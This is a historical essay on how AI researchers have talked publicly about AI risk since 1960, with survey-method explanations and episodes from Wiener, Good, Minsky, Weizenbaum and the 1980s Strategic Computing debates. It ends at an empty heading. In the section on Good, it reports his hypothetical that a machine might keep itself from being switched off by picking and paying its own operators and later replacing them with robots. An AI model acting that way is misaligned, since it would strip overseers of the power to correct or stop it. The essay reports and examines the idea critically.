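# How AI Researchers Have Talked About the Risks of AI in Public Since the 1960s

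## Who speaks for AI science, and what they have called a risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do what people do by thinking, such as proving a theorem, holding a conversation or planning a journey. AI researchers date the field's founding to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Within a few years, scientists were arguing in public about what such machines might do to the people who built them. *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology, dates the mathematician Norbert Wiener's "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" to May 1960. The argument has continued since then in interviews, essays, open letters and, much later, surveys. AI scientists have issued warnings and mocked them, sometimes in the same year and about the same machines.

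### Who counts as an AI researcher

An AI researcher is someone who builds or studies AI systems professionally. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the early work on the neural networks behind today's systems, are clear examples. This definition excludes Stephen Hawking, who was a physicist; Elon Musk, an executive who has founded and funded AI companies but has no research record in the field; and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote the 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

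Press coverage often blurs these distinctions. Hawking told a technology conference in Lisbon in November 2017 that effective AI could be the best or the worst event in the history of civilisation. Fortune covered the remark under the headline *Stephen Hawking Isn’t Sure Whether Artificial Intelligence Will End Poverty*, and Detrick (2017) noted there that Hawking had given similar warnings before. Two years earlier, thousands of AI and robotics researchers had signed an open letter against autonomous weapons, and Scientific American named Hawking and Musk first among the signatories.

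Some AI researchers resent this. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once ran MIT's AI laboratory, gave the news site TechCrunch an interview in 2017, which a blog reposted as *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017). Asked about Musk's claim that AI is an existential threat, he said that Hawking and the astronomer Martin Rees had also made it, and that what they had in common was that "they don't work in AI".

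Whether someone is an AI researcher is a weak guide to whether they are right about the danger. A physicist can be right about AI, and people who build a technology are not especially good at predicting it. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), who ran the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time, concede in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. The distinction matters because "Scientists fear AI" is a claim about what a profession believes, and Hawking's opinion is not evidence for or against it.

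Surveys of AI researchers need a rule for who counts as one, and the rules differ a good deal. Grace and colleagues wrote to people who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Bostrom and Müller, 2025) reprints the letter that the two philosophers sent in 2013 to the 100 most-cited people in the field. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (2019) recruited through mailing lists and kept anyone who either called themselves an AI researcher or had published at one of five conferences, which left 98 people in one survey and 86 in another.

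The looser word "expert" can move the boundary of who counts as speaking for AI science even further. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and sees a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Of its 272 experts, 269 had at least two years of professional work on AI risk, and only nine said they worked for a frontier AI company (one that trains the most capable models). The panel is a sensible one for ranking risks but a poor guide to how worried the profession is, since a researcher who thinks the whole subject is overblown has probably never worked on it and so would not qualify.

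### Five dangers

Five dangers recur in what researchers have told the public. They overlap, and many of the quarrels are about which one deserves attention first.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that economists disagree about the likely extent of job loss from AI. Some expect new jobs to make up for the old, while others expect lower employment and wages. Evidence up to late 2025 showed no effect on total employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

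Military use and misuse belong together because in both the system does what its user wants, and the danger comes from the user's aims. Examples include an army fielding a weapon that picks its own targets, a fraudster cloning a voice, and someone without training asking a chatbot for help with a pathogen. Bengio and colleagues devote sections to crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons, but none to the weapons that armies field themselves. A reader who knows only that literature could miss how much researchers have said about war.

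People can also hand their judgment over to machines without being forced to, as when a judge follows a risk score or a doctor stops checking the software's diagnosis. Bengio and colleagues class this under "risks to human autonomy" and describe automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. People could take these decisions back at any time, but they might not, or after some years they might no longer know how.

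Present harms are damage from systems already in use: bias, surveillance, disinformation, and job loss where it has begun. The label refers more to when the damage happens than to what kind it is, and speakers often use it to reproach colleagues who talk about the far future. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), almost all critics of two famous 2023 letters about advanced AI complained that the signers had neglected current problems. Bengio and colleagues covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage in the 2025 edition of their official assessment, but left them out in 2026 to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities.

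Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. Bengio and colleagues add that there must be no clear path to regaining control, which excludes malfunctions that engineers can quickly fix. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases involving one system or many, whether accidental or intentional, such as when people deliberately release highly autonomous systems. Many versions of the worry assume an intelligence explosion, the idea in I. J. Good's 1965 paper that machines able to design better machines would quickly leave human intelligence behind.

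Loss of control over AI could end in extinction, but the two are easily confused. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) says that losing control over a superintelligence could have "catastrophic or even existential consequences". The word "could" matters because people might lose control over only one network or company, leaving humanity damaged but in charge. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. Grace and colleagues asked researchers for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Someone who expects people to live comfortably under machines they can never again overrule should therefore give a high number. News reports that describe the answers as the "chance of extinction" leave out the disempowerment part of the question.

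### Frames

Two researchers can agree on every fact about a system and still leave an audience with opposite impressions. *Framing*, by the communication scholar Entman (1993), gives the standard account of how this happens. He wrote that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", meaning easier to notice and remember. A speaker can use a frame to define a problem, identify its cause, make a moral judgment and propose a remedy. A single sentence may serve several of these functions or none.

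When people talk about AI, it is useful to ask what they say the danger is, who causes it, how soon it will come and what should be done. This invented sentence answers none of those questions: "A hospital now uses an AI system to decide which patients a doctor sees first." Here is the same example under three frames.

- Present harms: "A hospital is sending poor patients to the back of the queue on the word of software that learned from biased records, and inspectors should audit it this week."
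- Loss of control: "A hospital has handed a life-and-death decision to a system that its own makers cannot explain, and unless they stop and learn how to correct such systems, a day will come when nobody can."
- Progress: "A hospital is getting its sickest patients to a doctor sooner, and the real danger is that nervous regulators will keep other hospitals from doing the same."

All three versions could be true of one hospital. The blame shifts from the hospital to the makers to the regulators, and the deadline moves from this week to some unnamed day. Each version also leaves things out, and Entman thought a frame's omissions were as important as what it includes. Nobody who heard only the sentence about progress would think to ask about the records. He also warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone, because audiences bring their own ideas.

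### What an interview, a letter and a survey can show

A journalist chooses which researcher to interview and what to ask, and an editor chooses which answer goes into the headline. An interview records one researcher's views and cannot show how many colleagues agreed. Interviews are still the best source for a researcher's reasons and doubts, and for most of the period before 2000 little else exists apart from essays, where the writer at least controls the wording.

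Signing an open letter does not prove that a person agrees with all of it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on existential risk, published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signers to ask why they had signed. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed, and a large majority did not subscribe to the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and an anonymous signer had not read all of it. They signed mostly to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Struckman and Kupiec heard only from signers who chose to reply, so their proportions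 may be off, but even a few such cases show that people sign letters they don't fully agree with.

Signature counts on letters also don't measure how common a view is among AI researchers. The pause letter had more than 50,000 signatures within two months, but nobody can say what share of AI researchers signed it, or whether the rest disagreed, disliked the wording or never saw it.

The organisers of a survey draw up a list of people and ask them all the same questions, so they know how many people they asked and can report how the answers were distributed. That distribution depends on the questions and on who replied.

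### How to read a survey number

Suppose ten researchers say how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similar disaster, and give these percentages:

0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40, 80

The median is the middle answer when the answers are put in order. With ten answers, it is the average of the middle two, which are both 5% here, so the median is 5%. The mean is the total divided by the number of answers, which is 162 ÷ 10 = 16.2%. The two most worried people account for 120 of those 162 points. If the most worried person had said 30% instead of 80%, the mean would be 11.2% and the median would still be 5%.

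These ten answers are invented, but their median and mean match those that Grace and colleagues obtained from 1,321 researchers in 2023. A reporter could accurately write that the typical researcher puts the risk at 5%, that researchers on average put it at 16%, or that four in ten put it at 10% or more. The mean is higher than the median, which is the middle of the range of answers when ranked, because some people are very worried.

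Now suppose that the organisers had invited 40 people to get those ten answers. The response rate, the share of people invited who answered, is 25%. Non-response bias is the error that arises when those who answer differ in opinion from those who do not. For a mean, it is the share who stayed silent multiplied by the gap between the two groups. If the thirty silent researchers would all have said 1%, the bias is

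0.75 × (16.2 − 1) = 11.4 percentage points,

and the true mean for all forty is 4.8%. The true median is 1%. But if the silent thirty think just as the ten do, the gap is zero and so is the bias, at exactly the same response rate.

A low response rate is therefore only a warning that a survey may be biased. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) describes a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between non-response and bias. In another test, pollsters ran a quick survey with a 25% response rate alongside a slower one that reached 50%, and 77 of 84 comparisons were statistically indistinguishable. AAPOR's *Response Rates* (2022), a guide from the American pollsters' professional association, advises readers to treat all response rates with scepticism and look for other signs of quality.

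Survey results can be biased when the subject affects who answers. The National Research Council notes that people who do volunteer work answer surveys more readily than others, so surveys with low response rates tend to overstate volunteering, and the usual statistical corrections don't remove the bias. Something similar could happen with AI if worried researchers are more willing than uninterested ones to answer questions about catastrophe. Bostrom and Müller told the people they invited that the results would reflect researchers' real views only if nearly everybody answered. Grace and colleagues, who had a response rate of 15%, kept their invitations vague about the subject for this reason, and they found no large bias when they checked.

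*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people attending a Harvard event on the topic, using a question adapted from Grace and colleagues. Before the event began, their median answer was in the 40–60% band, compared with 5% for the researchers Grace and colleagues had surveyed. The attendees had chosen to come to an event on this subject, which probably explains much of the gap. It can't explain all of it, because they were also a different population, surveyed two years later with slightly different wording.

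A framing effect is a change in answers caused by the wording of a question, not its content. In a classic experiment that Entman retells, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. Given a plan that would certainly save 200 and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one, 72% chose the certain plan. When the same plan was described as one under which 400 people would die, 22% chose it. AI researchers also seem susceptible. In 2023 they gave even odds that machines would outdo people at every *task* by 2047, but put the same odds on machines being able to take over every *occupation* only by 2116. Grace and colleagues point out that the two sets of questions also differed in other ways.

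### Booms and slumps

The date of a warning or dismissal matters because AI has gone through several cycles of enthusiasm and disappointment, and the mood in 1965 was different from the mood in 1990.

- 1956 to 1973: Early programs proved theorems and solved puzzles, and many of the founders expected human-level machines within a generation. The US military's research agency, ARPA, paid for much of the work with few conditions. Machine translation was an early casualty, losing its American funding after a damning report in 1966.
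- 1974 to 1980: The first "AI winter", a period of reduced money and interest. James Lighthill, a mathematician, had told the British research council in 1973 that the field had not delivered what it promised, and funders in Britain and the United States cut back. The historian Thomas Haigh disputes the name, since membership of the main American AI society nearly tripled between 1973 and 1978.
- 1980 to 1987: Companies bought expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, and by 1985 were spending over a billion dollars a year on AI. Japan, the United States and Britain started large state programmes.
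- 1987 to about 2000: The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, expert systems proved costly to maintain, and a second winter followed.
- About 2000 to 2011: Interest recovered slowly.
- 2012 to 2022: Neural networks with many layers, the method known as deep learning, began to beat older techniques, and money poured in from technology companies.
- From November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI became a subject of daily news. Governments held their first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. By February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the number of people using leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more, and the boom was still running at the end of that year.

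## Interviews and essays from 1960 to 1979

On 27 December 1959, early in AI's first boom, Norbert Wiener gave a lecture in Chicago to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, whose journal, *Science*, printed it the following May. Wiener, who taught mathematics at MIT, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He was a borderline case of an AI researcher, since he did not write AI programs. His main evidence in the lecture was a machine that had learned to play checkers. Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer who had written the company's checkers program and was clearly an AI researcher, answered him in *Science* that September.

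### Wiener and Samuel in *Science*

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, began by rejecting the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it and must therefore stay under their control. His counterexample was checkers. A simple checkers program scores every possible move, using fixed weights for factors such as pieces gained or mobility, and plays the move that scores highest. A learning program also stops from time to time, reviews its past games, works out which weights would have fitted the wins better than the losses, and plays on with those weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such a program could beat the person who wrote it.

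He then turned to speed. Perhaps people can understand any machine they build, given enough time, but a fast machine may finish its task long before they understand it. In that case, he warned, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

Wiener then turned to fables in which magic grants a wish literally, such as the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom carries water until the boy nearly drowns. His industrial version was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner could go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded that if people cannot step in once a machine has started, they had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He thought armies might soon use learning machines to decide when to launch a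 nuclear attack. Such a machine could train only on war games, and if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, it might win on points at the cost of national survival.

This argument requires only a machine with a badly chosen goal, high speed and no practical way to interrupt it. The machine does not need to have a will or be cleverer than people in general. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) treats the argument as an early statement of what researchers now call value alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act on the aims people actually have.

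Wiener confused his argument by comparing machines to slaves. Masters want slaves to be both clever and obedient, he wrote, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He concluded that as machines improved, they were getting closer to dominating people, as the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler had prophesied. This claim is about machines that resist their owners, and neither the checkers program nor the bottle factory supports it.

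Samuel disputed that claim. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reprints the core of his reply, which opens, "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic". He went on to say that a machine has no will of its own and that, apart from rare malfunctions, its output comes only from what people put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer also wrote. The machine can do nothing new until someone has instructed it how to proceed. Samuel concluded that anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either that magic exists or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

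The weak point in Samuel's argument is the "subsidiary intentions". The apprentice told the broom to fetch water, and the flood followed from that instruction. Samuel showed that a machine's goals come from people, but Wiener had already assumed this in his bottle factory example. Samuel didn't explain how a programmer can foresee everything that will follow from an instruction, when his own program had arrived at a way of playing that he could not beat. His last step also depends on a view of human beings that some of his colleagues rejected. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, held that a person is no more and no less determinate than a computer.

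Wiener did not say how anyone could write down a purpose completely, or check that they had done so. He also did not explain why a factory owner would go six months without looking in the warehouse. It is hard to disagree with his general advice that scientists should use their imagination about where new powers might lead, but the advice is difficult to act on.

A 1960 newspaper page, reproduced in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, covered Samuel's reply under the headline "IBM Experts Say Electronic Brains Offer No Threat To Taking Over Man's World". IBM sold computers and had reason to reassure the public, but Samuel seems to have been sincere. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, accused the late Wiener of an "almost paranoid obsession"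 with the dangers of automation and judged his fears "largely unjustified". Twenty years without a disaster were fair evidence about the computers of those years, but weaker evidence about fast learning machines that nobody can interrupt, since hardly anyone had built one.

In his 1956 autobiography, which IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2017) quotes, Wiener described deciding to move from "the greatest secrecy" to "the greatest publicity" about new technology. He gave one of his last interviews in February 1964, a month before his death, and U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* prints it in full. By then he mostly blamed people. Asked whether computers might get the upper hand, he said there was definitely a danger, and that it was "essentially intellectual laziness". If people let themselves become less smart than their machines, he said, that would be suicide,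 not murder. He thought only 10 per cent of computer use was intelligent. He called using war games to program decisions about nuclear war "top-level foolishness", because no one had ever fought such a war and there were no experts to learn from.

### Fortune in 1964, and Simon on jobs

That October the business magazine Fortune ran a long article on AI, *Will the computer outwit man?* Burck (1964) sorted the public's fears into three kinds: that computers would cause intolerable unemployment, that they would become intelligent enough to leave people in a humiliating second place, and that people would let them make decisions, including moral ones, that people ought to make themselves.

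Burck included conflicting views from researchers on superior machines. Marvin Minsky of MIT expected an era of "intelligent problem-solving machines", and Simon stood by some bold forecasts. Samuel thought people would stay on top because they would have to understand thinking better than the machine did to instruct it. He conceded one possible exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently, and guessed that the chance of building one was about the same as that of every American having a coronary on the same night. Burck also offered a reassuring estimate that copying the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. That estimate is too high by a factor of roughly a hundred million, because he gave the brain 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, which would cost about $10.5 billion at those prices.

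Warnings about leaving decisions to computers came mostly from people at the edge of AI or outside it. Ulric Neisser, a psychologist who had written about pattern recognition with an AI researcher at MIT, said that computer intelligence was "shallowly motivated". He thought this did not matter in technical work, where success is easy to define, but mattered a great deal in social, military or moral decisions. People expect a human decision-maker to do the right thing in unforeseen circumstances, and a computer could deal only with those its programmer had anticipated. David Johnson of the University of Washington and the psychologist Arthur Kobler had argued something similar in *Science*. They warned that a computer might route a highway by physical factors alone and overlook how ugly it would be. People would also be tempted to accept a computer's tidy answers without making the value judgments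 the decision required, and military systems might react too quickly for the officers nominally in charge to exercise any judgment.

Burck called this a "one-sided case" based on supposition, not experience, though he added that only fools would ignore it. He trusted competition to protect business, since smarter rivals would easily beat any company that let a machine replace its own judgment.

Sixty years later, Fortune's AI editor presented that reassurance as a warning. Kahn (2024), in *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI*, quotes the line about smarter rivals as Burck's warning to companies and presents the third fear as Burck's own broader point. In the original, Burck was describing a fear that other people held, and he then explained why he expected business to avoid the mistake. The headline is also misleading, because the warnings in the article did not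 come from Samuel, Simon, Newell or Minsky, the AI researchers who got the most space in it.

Burck spent one paragraph on unemployment, a question he thought the magazine had already settled. Others were less sure. The Wilson Quarterly's *Automation Anxiety* describes automation as widely discussed at mid-century among journalists, social scientists and policymakers. In 1964 a group of activists and academics, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, told President Lyndon Johnson that automation was breaking the link between work and income. A sceptical essay in The New York Review of Books responded by citing a Labor Department study of the country's 36 largest industries. The study found no likelihood of computerisation in 16 of them over the coming decade, and found that only 14 could possibly use computers to control production itself.

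Simon, an economist as well as an AI researcher, expected computers to be able to do any job a person could do, and soon, but he did not expect mass unemployment. His argument in the 1960s rested on comparative advantage, the principle that people and countries do best by specialising in what they are relatively good at. Even if machines were better than people at everything, their lead would be larger in some jobs than in others. Because machines cost money, employers would use them where their lead was largest and hire people for the rest, and higher productivity would make society richer. In 1966 he dismissed the "bogeyman of automation" as a distraction from real problems, such as poverty and the nuclear bomb.

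The principle guarantees that people will have something to do, but not that they will earn a living wage. Wiener had already pointed out in his 1964 interview that a man working with his muscles could no longer produce enough energy to pay for his own food. He expected computers to have a similar effect on much other work. His answer was that "we can no longer value a man by the jobs he does", but he did not explain how an economy would do this.

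### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good was a British mathematician who had broken codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), he predicted that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought the way the machines handled it would determine whether it led to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people.

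The most widely quoted version of I. J. Good's argument is in his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

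Readers who know only that passage may take Good for a prophet of doom. In fact, as a piece on Gizmodo points out, people who quote him usually leave out the paper's first sentence, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", and often the proviso about control too. In 1965 he was arguing for building the thing. Much of the paper concerns how the brain might store meaning and memories, since he thought a designer would need to know. (He later changed his mind about whether such a machine would save anyone.)

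The definition implies that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, but not that the improvements would come quickly or keep coming. Each generation might be harder to improve than the last, or have to wait years for new hardware. The proviso is also a problem because people would be relying on the machine's advice about how to control it, and that advice is worth having only if the machine is already docile.

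Good returned to the question of control in 1970. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a chronology of early arguments about AI as a possible catastrophe, quotes his reply to the suggestion that people could always switch the machine off. He said the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and choose older men who had no fear of losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. He hoped that researchers would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980 and wanted someone to start an association for this.

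### Life magazine and the robot Shakey

The subject reached a much larger audience on 20 November 1970, when Life magazine published an article by the journalist Brad Darrach about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute in California. Shakey could slowly find its way around a few rooms and push blocks. Darrach called it the first electronic person.

Darrach attributed the most alarming lines in the article to Minsky. He quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human would exist in three to eight years, and that it would educate itself to genius level within months. According to Darrach, Minsky also said that once computers had control, people might never get it back, and that if people were lucky, the machines might keep them as pets.

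In an interview with the computer scientist David Stork, published in the 1997 book *HAL's Legacy*, Minsky said that the quoted forecast was made up. It is his word against another man's, given about a quarter of a century later, and he had an obvious reason to deny a prediction that had failed. But the forecast's timetable fits poorly with his earlier estimates. In Burck's article, he estimated that computers would need thirty years to become smarter than people in many ways, and thought that even a reasonable conversation with one might take ten. His estimate for a machine of average human intelligence would have had to shrink dramatically between 1964 and 1970, though progress in those years gave little reason for it.

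Minsky's objection to the timetable does not settle whether he made the remark about pets, or whether he was joking if he did. The quotation is poor evidence of what he believed and no evidence of what AI researchers in general believed in 1970, but it does show how a leading researcher's views were presented to several million readers.

### The meeting at Villa Serbelloni

In June 1972, ten men met for five days at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como in Italy, to discuss what intelligent machines might do to society. Donald Michie, who ran the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh and had worked with Good at Bletchley Park, spent almost two years arranging the meeting with the Rockefeller Foundation. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs it from archives. Nine of the ten came from computing research or related industries. The tenth, Lord Balfour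 of Burleigh of the Bank of Scotland, attended as a "lay assessor". The villa's director said the group badly needed anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

The computer scientist Cordell Green wrote an outline of the discussion, and his list of risks is a long one:

- people losing freedom as decisions pass to machines
- losing control of systems too complex to understand
- automatic networks running cities with no regard for human values
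- "aids for political megalomaniacs"
- democratic governments using new means of detection, persuasion and coercion against their citizens
- cut-throat international competition in machine intelligence

On the first and last days, Michie also handed out a questionnaire that included a question about whether there was a significant risk of an eventual "take-over" by machines. He later published the results of a wider poll. The group discussed a few remedies, such as state monitoring of who could use large databases and research on programs that could understand other programs.

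They then signed a conclusion that committed them to nothing. It stated that computing could be seen to have increasingly important social consequences, and that machine intelligence needed more time to develop. John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought it "too early to speculate". Yet in his planned speech for the meeting, he predicted that AI would help people understand the consequences of different policies much better than they already did.

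Powell calls the claim that it was too early "disingenuous" and attributes it partly to money. In 1971 Michie planned a meeting on the "social responsibility" of researchers and wrote to the foundation only about threats, including unemployment, military dangers and damage to the human self-image. He then learned that James Lighthill's review for the British government was likely to lead to cuts in his funding. By June 1972 the meeting's title had changed to "social implications", and the group was to list benefits as well.

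The timing fits but does not prove the motive, and Powell is more careful in the detail, writing only that the review "might have influenced" his priorities. Someone can also sincerely list a danger and sincerely think it is too early to act on it. McCarthy in particular may have meant what he said, since he expected AI to supply better answers than he could. Powell's other conclusion is better supported. Historians had tended to describe AI researchers of the 1970s as dismissive of social questions, with one lone dissenter. One historian, Margaret Boden, had written that McCarthy refused to come to Lake Como, but he was there.

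The public heard very little of this. Green's outline went unpublished, and Michie tried and failed to organize another meeting in 1974, 1975 and 1976. The Serbelloni list is good evidence of what researchers could foresee, but poor evidence of what they were telling others.

### Weizenbaum's book and McCarthy's review

In the published essays and interviews, AI researchers most often discussed loss of control and the surrender of human judgment, usually in connection with machines that nobody had yet built. Decisions about nuclear war were a favourite example of what no one should leave to a computer. Journalists and politicians were more concerned about job losses than AI researchers were. Few researchers apart from Good wrote about machines exterminating the human race. Researchers rarely mentioned fraud, other crime, or software treating particular groups unfairly, which is now a standard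 concern. They also said little in public about harm from the computers people were already using.

Joseph Weizenbaum, whom histories portray as a lone dissenter, was an exception. He taught computing at MIT and in 1966 had published ELIZA, a program that could imitate a psychotherapist by turning a user's statements back into questions. He was appalled when people confided in the program, which understood nothing, and some psychiatrists began to talk of automated therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers should not do certain jobs, even if they could. He thought that judging and counselling require an understanding that comes from living a human life, and that a machine's intelligence would always be alien to human life. He also objected to research on speech recognition, partly because it would make it cheaper for governments to listen in on conversations.

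In 1964 Neisser had complained that computers lacked human motives, which a better program might one day supply. Weizenbaum's objection would hold however good the program became. McCarthy had once asked him what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and Weizenbaum called even asking this a "monstrous obscenity". Richard Gregory, a psychologist who had worked with Michie in Edinburgh, had partly anticipated this view. In a 1971 paper that Michie presented at Serbelloni, Gregory discussed the prospect of a machine judge and, as Powell reports, argued that its social effects raised moral questions, which nobody could settle by measuring outcomes.

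McCarthy reviewed the book under the title *An Unreasonable Book* and called it "moralistic and incoherent". His more serious charge was that moralising that is both "vehement and vague" invites abuse by authorities, because an official with the power to stop immoral research would have no clear rule to follow. The objection is fair, since the book condemns whole lines of work, but it does not answer the point about judges. Michie, who believed that reason and technology were on balance forces for good, also reviewed the book and accused Weizenbaum of "demagogy".

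Weizenbaum sent *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976) by computer mail on 16 April, and began by saying that McCarthy had "all but undone" whatever merit the review had. The quarrel was bitter, considering how much the two sides agreed on. Powell notes that Weizenbaum and the Serbelloni group both worried about programs nobody could understand, side effects, and what computers would do to people's self-image. The Serbelloni group wanted more research before anyone acted on those worries, but Weizenbaum thought some of it should not be done.

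## Interviews and essays from 1980 to 2008

Weizenbaum had argued in 1976 that computers should not do certain jobs even if they could. In the 1980s, the best-organised critics of AI argued that computers were not capable of fighting a war. Companies were buying expert systems at the time, the Cold War had entered a tense period, and the Pentagon wanted AI for the battlefield. Other researchers worried about AI's effect on work. Only a few, some of them famous, wrote about machines surpassing people.

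### The Strategic Computing programme

In October 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, by then renamed DARPA, announced a plan to spend about $600 million over five years on faster computers and AI. *Strategic Computing* (DARPA, 1983) lists three initial applications: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for pilots overloaded with data, and a system to help manage battles around an aircraft carrier.

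DARPA wanted machines that could cope with surprises on the spot. Its planners illustrated the need with a story about a radar that tracked aircraft automatically. In a recent conflict, the other side sent planes in groups of four, which fanned out in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of each group until it lost all four planes. Programmers at home needed several days to write a fix and get it to the field.

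The main opposition came from Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) reconstructs the group's early years from archives and interviews. CPSR grew out of a 1981 mailing list at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto for people worried about nuclear war. Only some members were AI researchers. One was Terry Winograd, who had written a celebrated language-understanding program around 1970 and later became CPSR's president.

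Three founding members, Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, published their objection to the plan in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1984. Computers and People (1985) reprinted their follow-up article from a leading computing journal. They argued that designers can prepare a system only for situations they foresee, but the planners had named the unpredictability of war as the problem to solve. A person giving a friend directions does not need to mention fallen trees or flat tires, because the friend will know how to deal with them. Nobody knew how to write down that kind of common sense, and expert systems had less of it than a small child. The three did not object to military projects as such, and they called AI an important technology.

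As evidence, they cited the American missile-warning system, which regularly gave false alarms. The causes had included a moonrise, a flock of geese, a failing chip that inserted numbers into a message about incoming missiles, and a training tape that an operator had mounted on the wrong drive. Each time, people had had long enough to realise that something was wrong, but faster automatic systems would take that time away.

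The false alarms are good evidence for keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons, but weaker evidence that no machine could ever have common sense, which was a prediction about research nobody had done. The three critics also read too much into one passage when they concluded that DARPA was planning automatic control of strategic weapons. DARPA's planners had written that a "projected" missile defence would probably need "almost complete reliance" on automated systems. The planners gave this as an extreme example of the general problem, and none of their three applications controlled nuclear missiles.

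Still, DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, had given the critics cause for alarm. At a Senate hearing in April 1984, Joseph Biden asked him what would happen if the president made a mistake. Cooper replied, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." Biden said the answer had convinced him that he did not want Cooper running the programme.

The missile defence itself belonged to a separate programme, President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars". David Parnas, an expert on software engineering, resigned from its computing panel in 1985 and explained in *Software aspects of strategic defense systems* (1985) why he thought it would fail. Like CPSR, he argued that nobody could test such a system properly before the first real attack. The dispute reached the general public. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, Jacky lists his own June 1985 article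 in The Atlantic and a debate at MIT that the national press covered.

CPSR did not speak for the profession. Finn and DuPont report broad support for Strategic Computing among computer scientists, including some at the Xerox centre where CPSR began. Mark Stefik, who worked at the centre, judged the programme over-scheduled and poorly defined in places but "basically sound" in *Strategic computing at DARPA* (July 1985). John McCarthy, Weizenbaum's old opponent, drafted a plan for a group with the same name but a different purpose. His *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility* (1984), a note in his computer files, proposed that responsible professionals should promote good uses of computers, starting with databases to catch people with fake medical and legal degrees.

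Supporters had an obvious interest, since the military paid for most American computer science. Critics faced consequences, though neither fact shows who was right about the software. Finn and DuPont found that a major computing conference denied CPSR a booth and that some members lost opportunities because of the military's hold on research money.

The programme never put its machines in charge of a war. According to *Computer technology*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history of the programme, its managers kept changing its goals, and after about 1990 it was absorbed into a project on supercomputers and networks. The reviewer thought it misleading to call the whole programme a failure. CPSR had objected mainly that AI would be unreliable in unforeseen situations, not that the managers would keep changing the goals, so the programme's end did not vindicate it.

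### Nilsson on jobs and income

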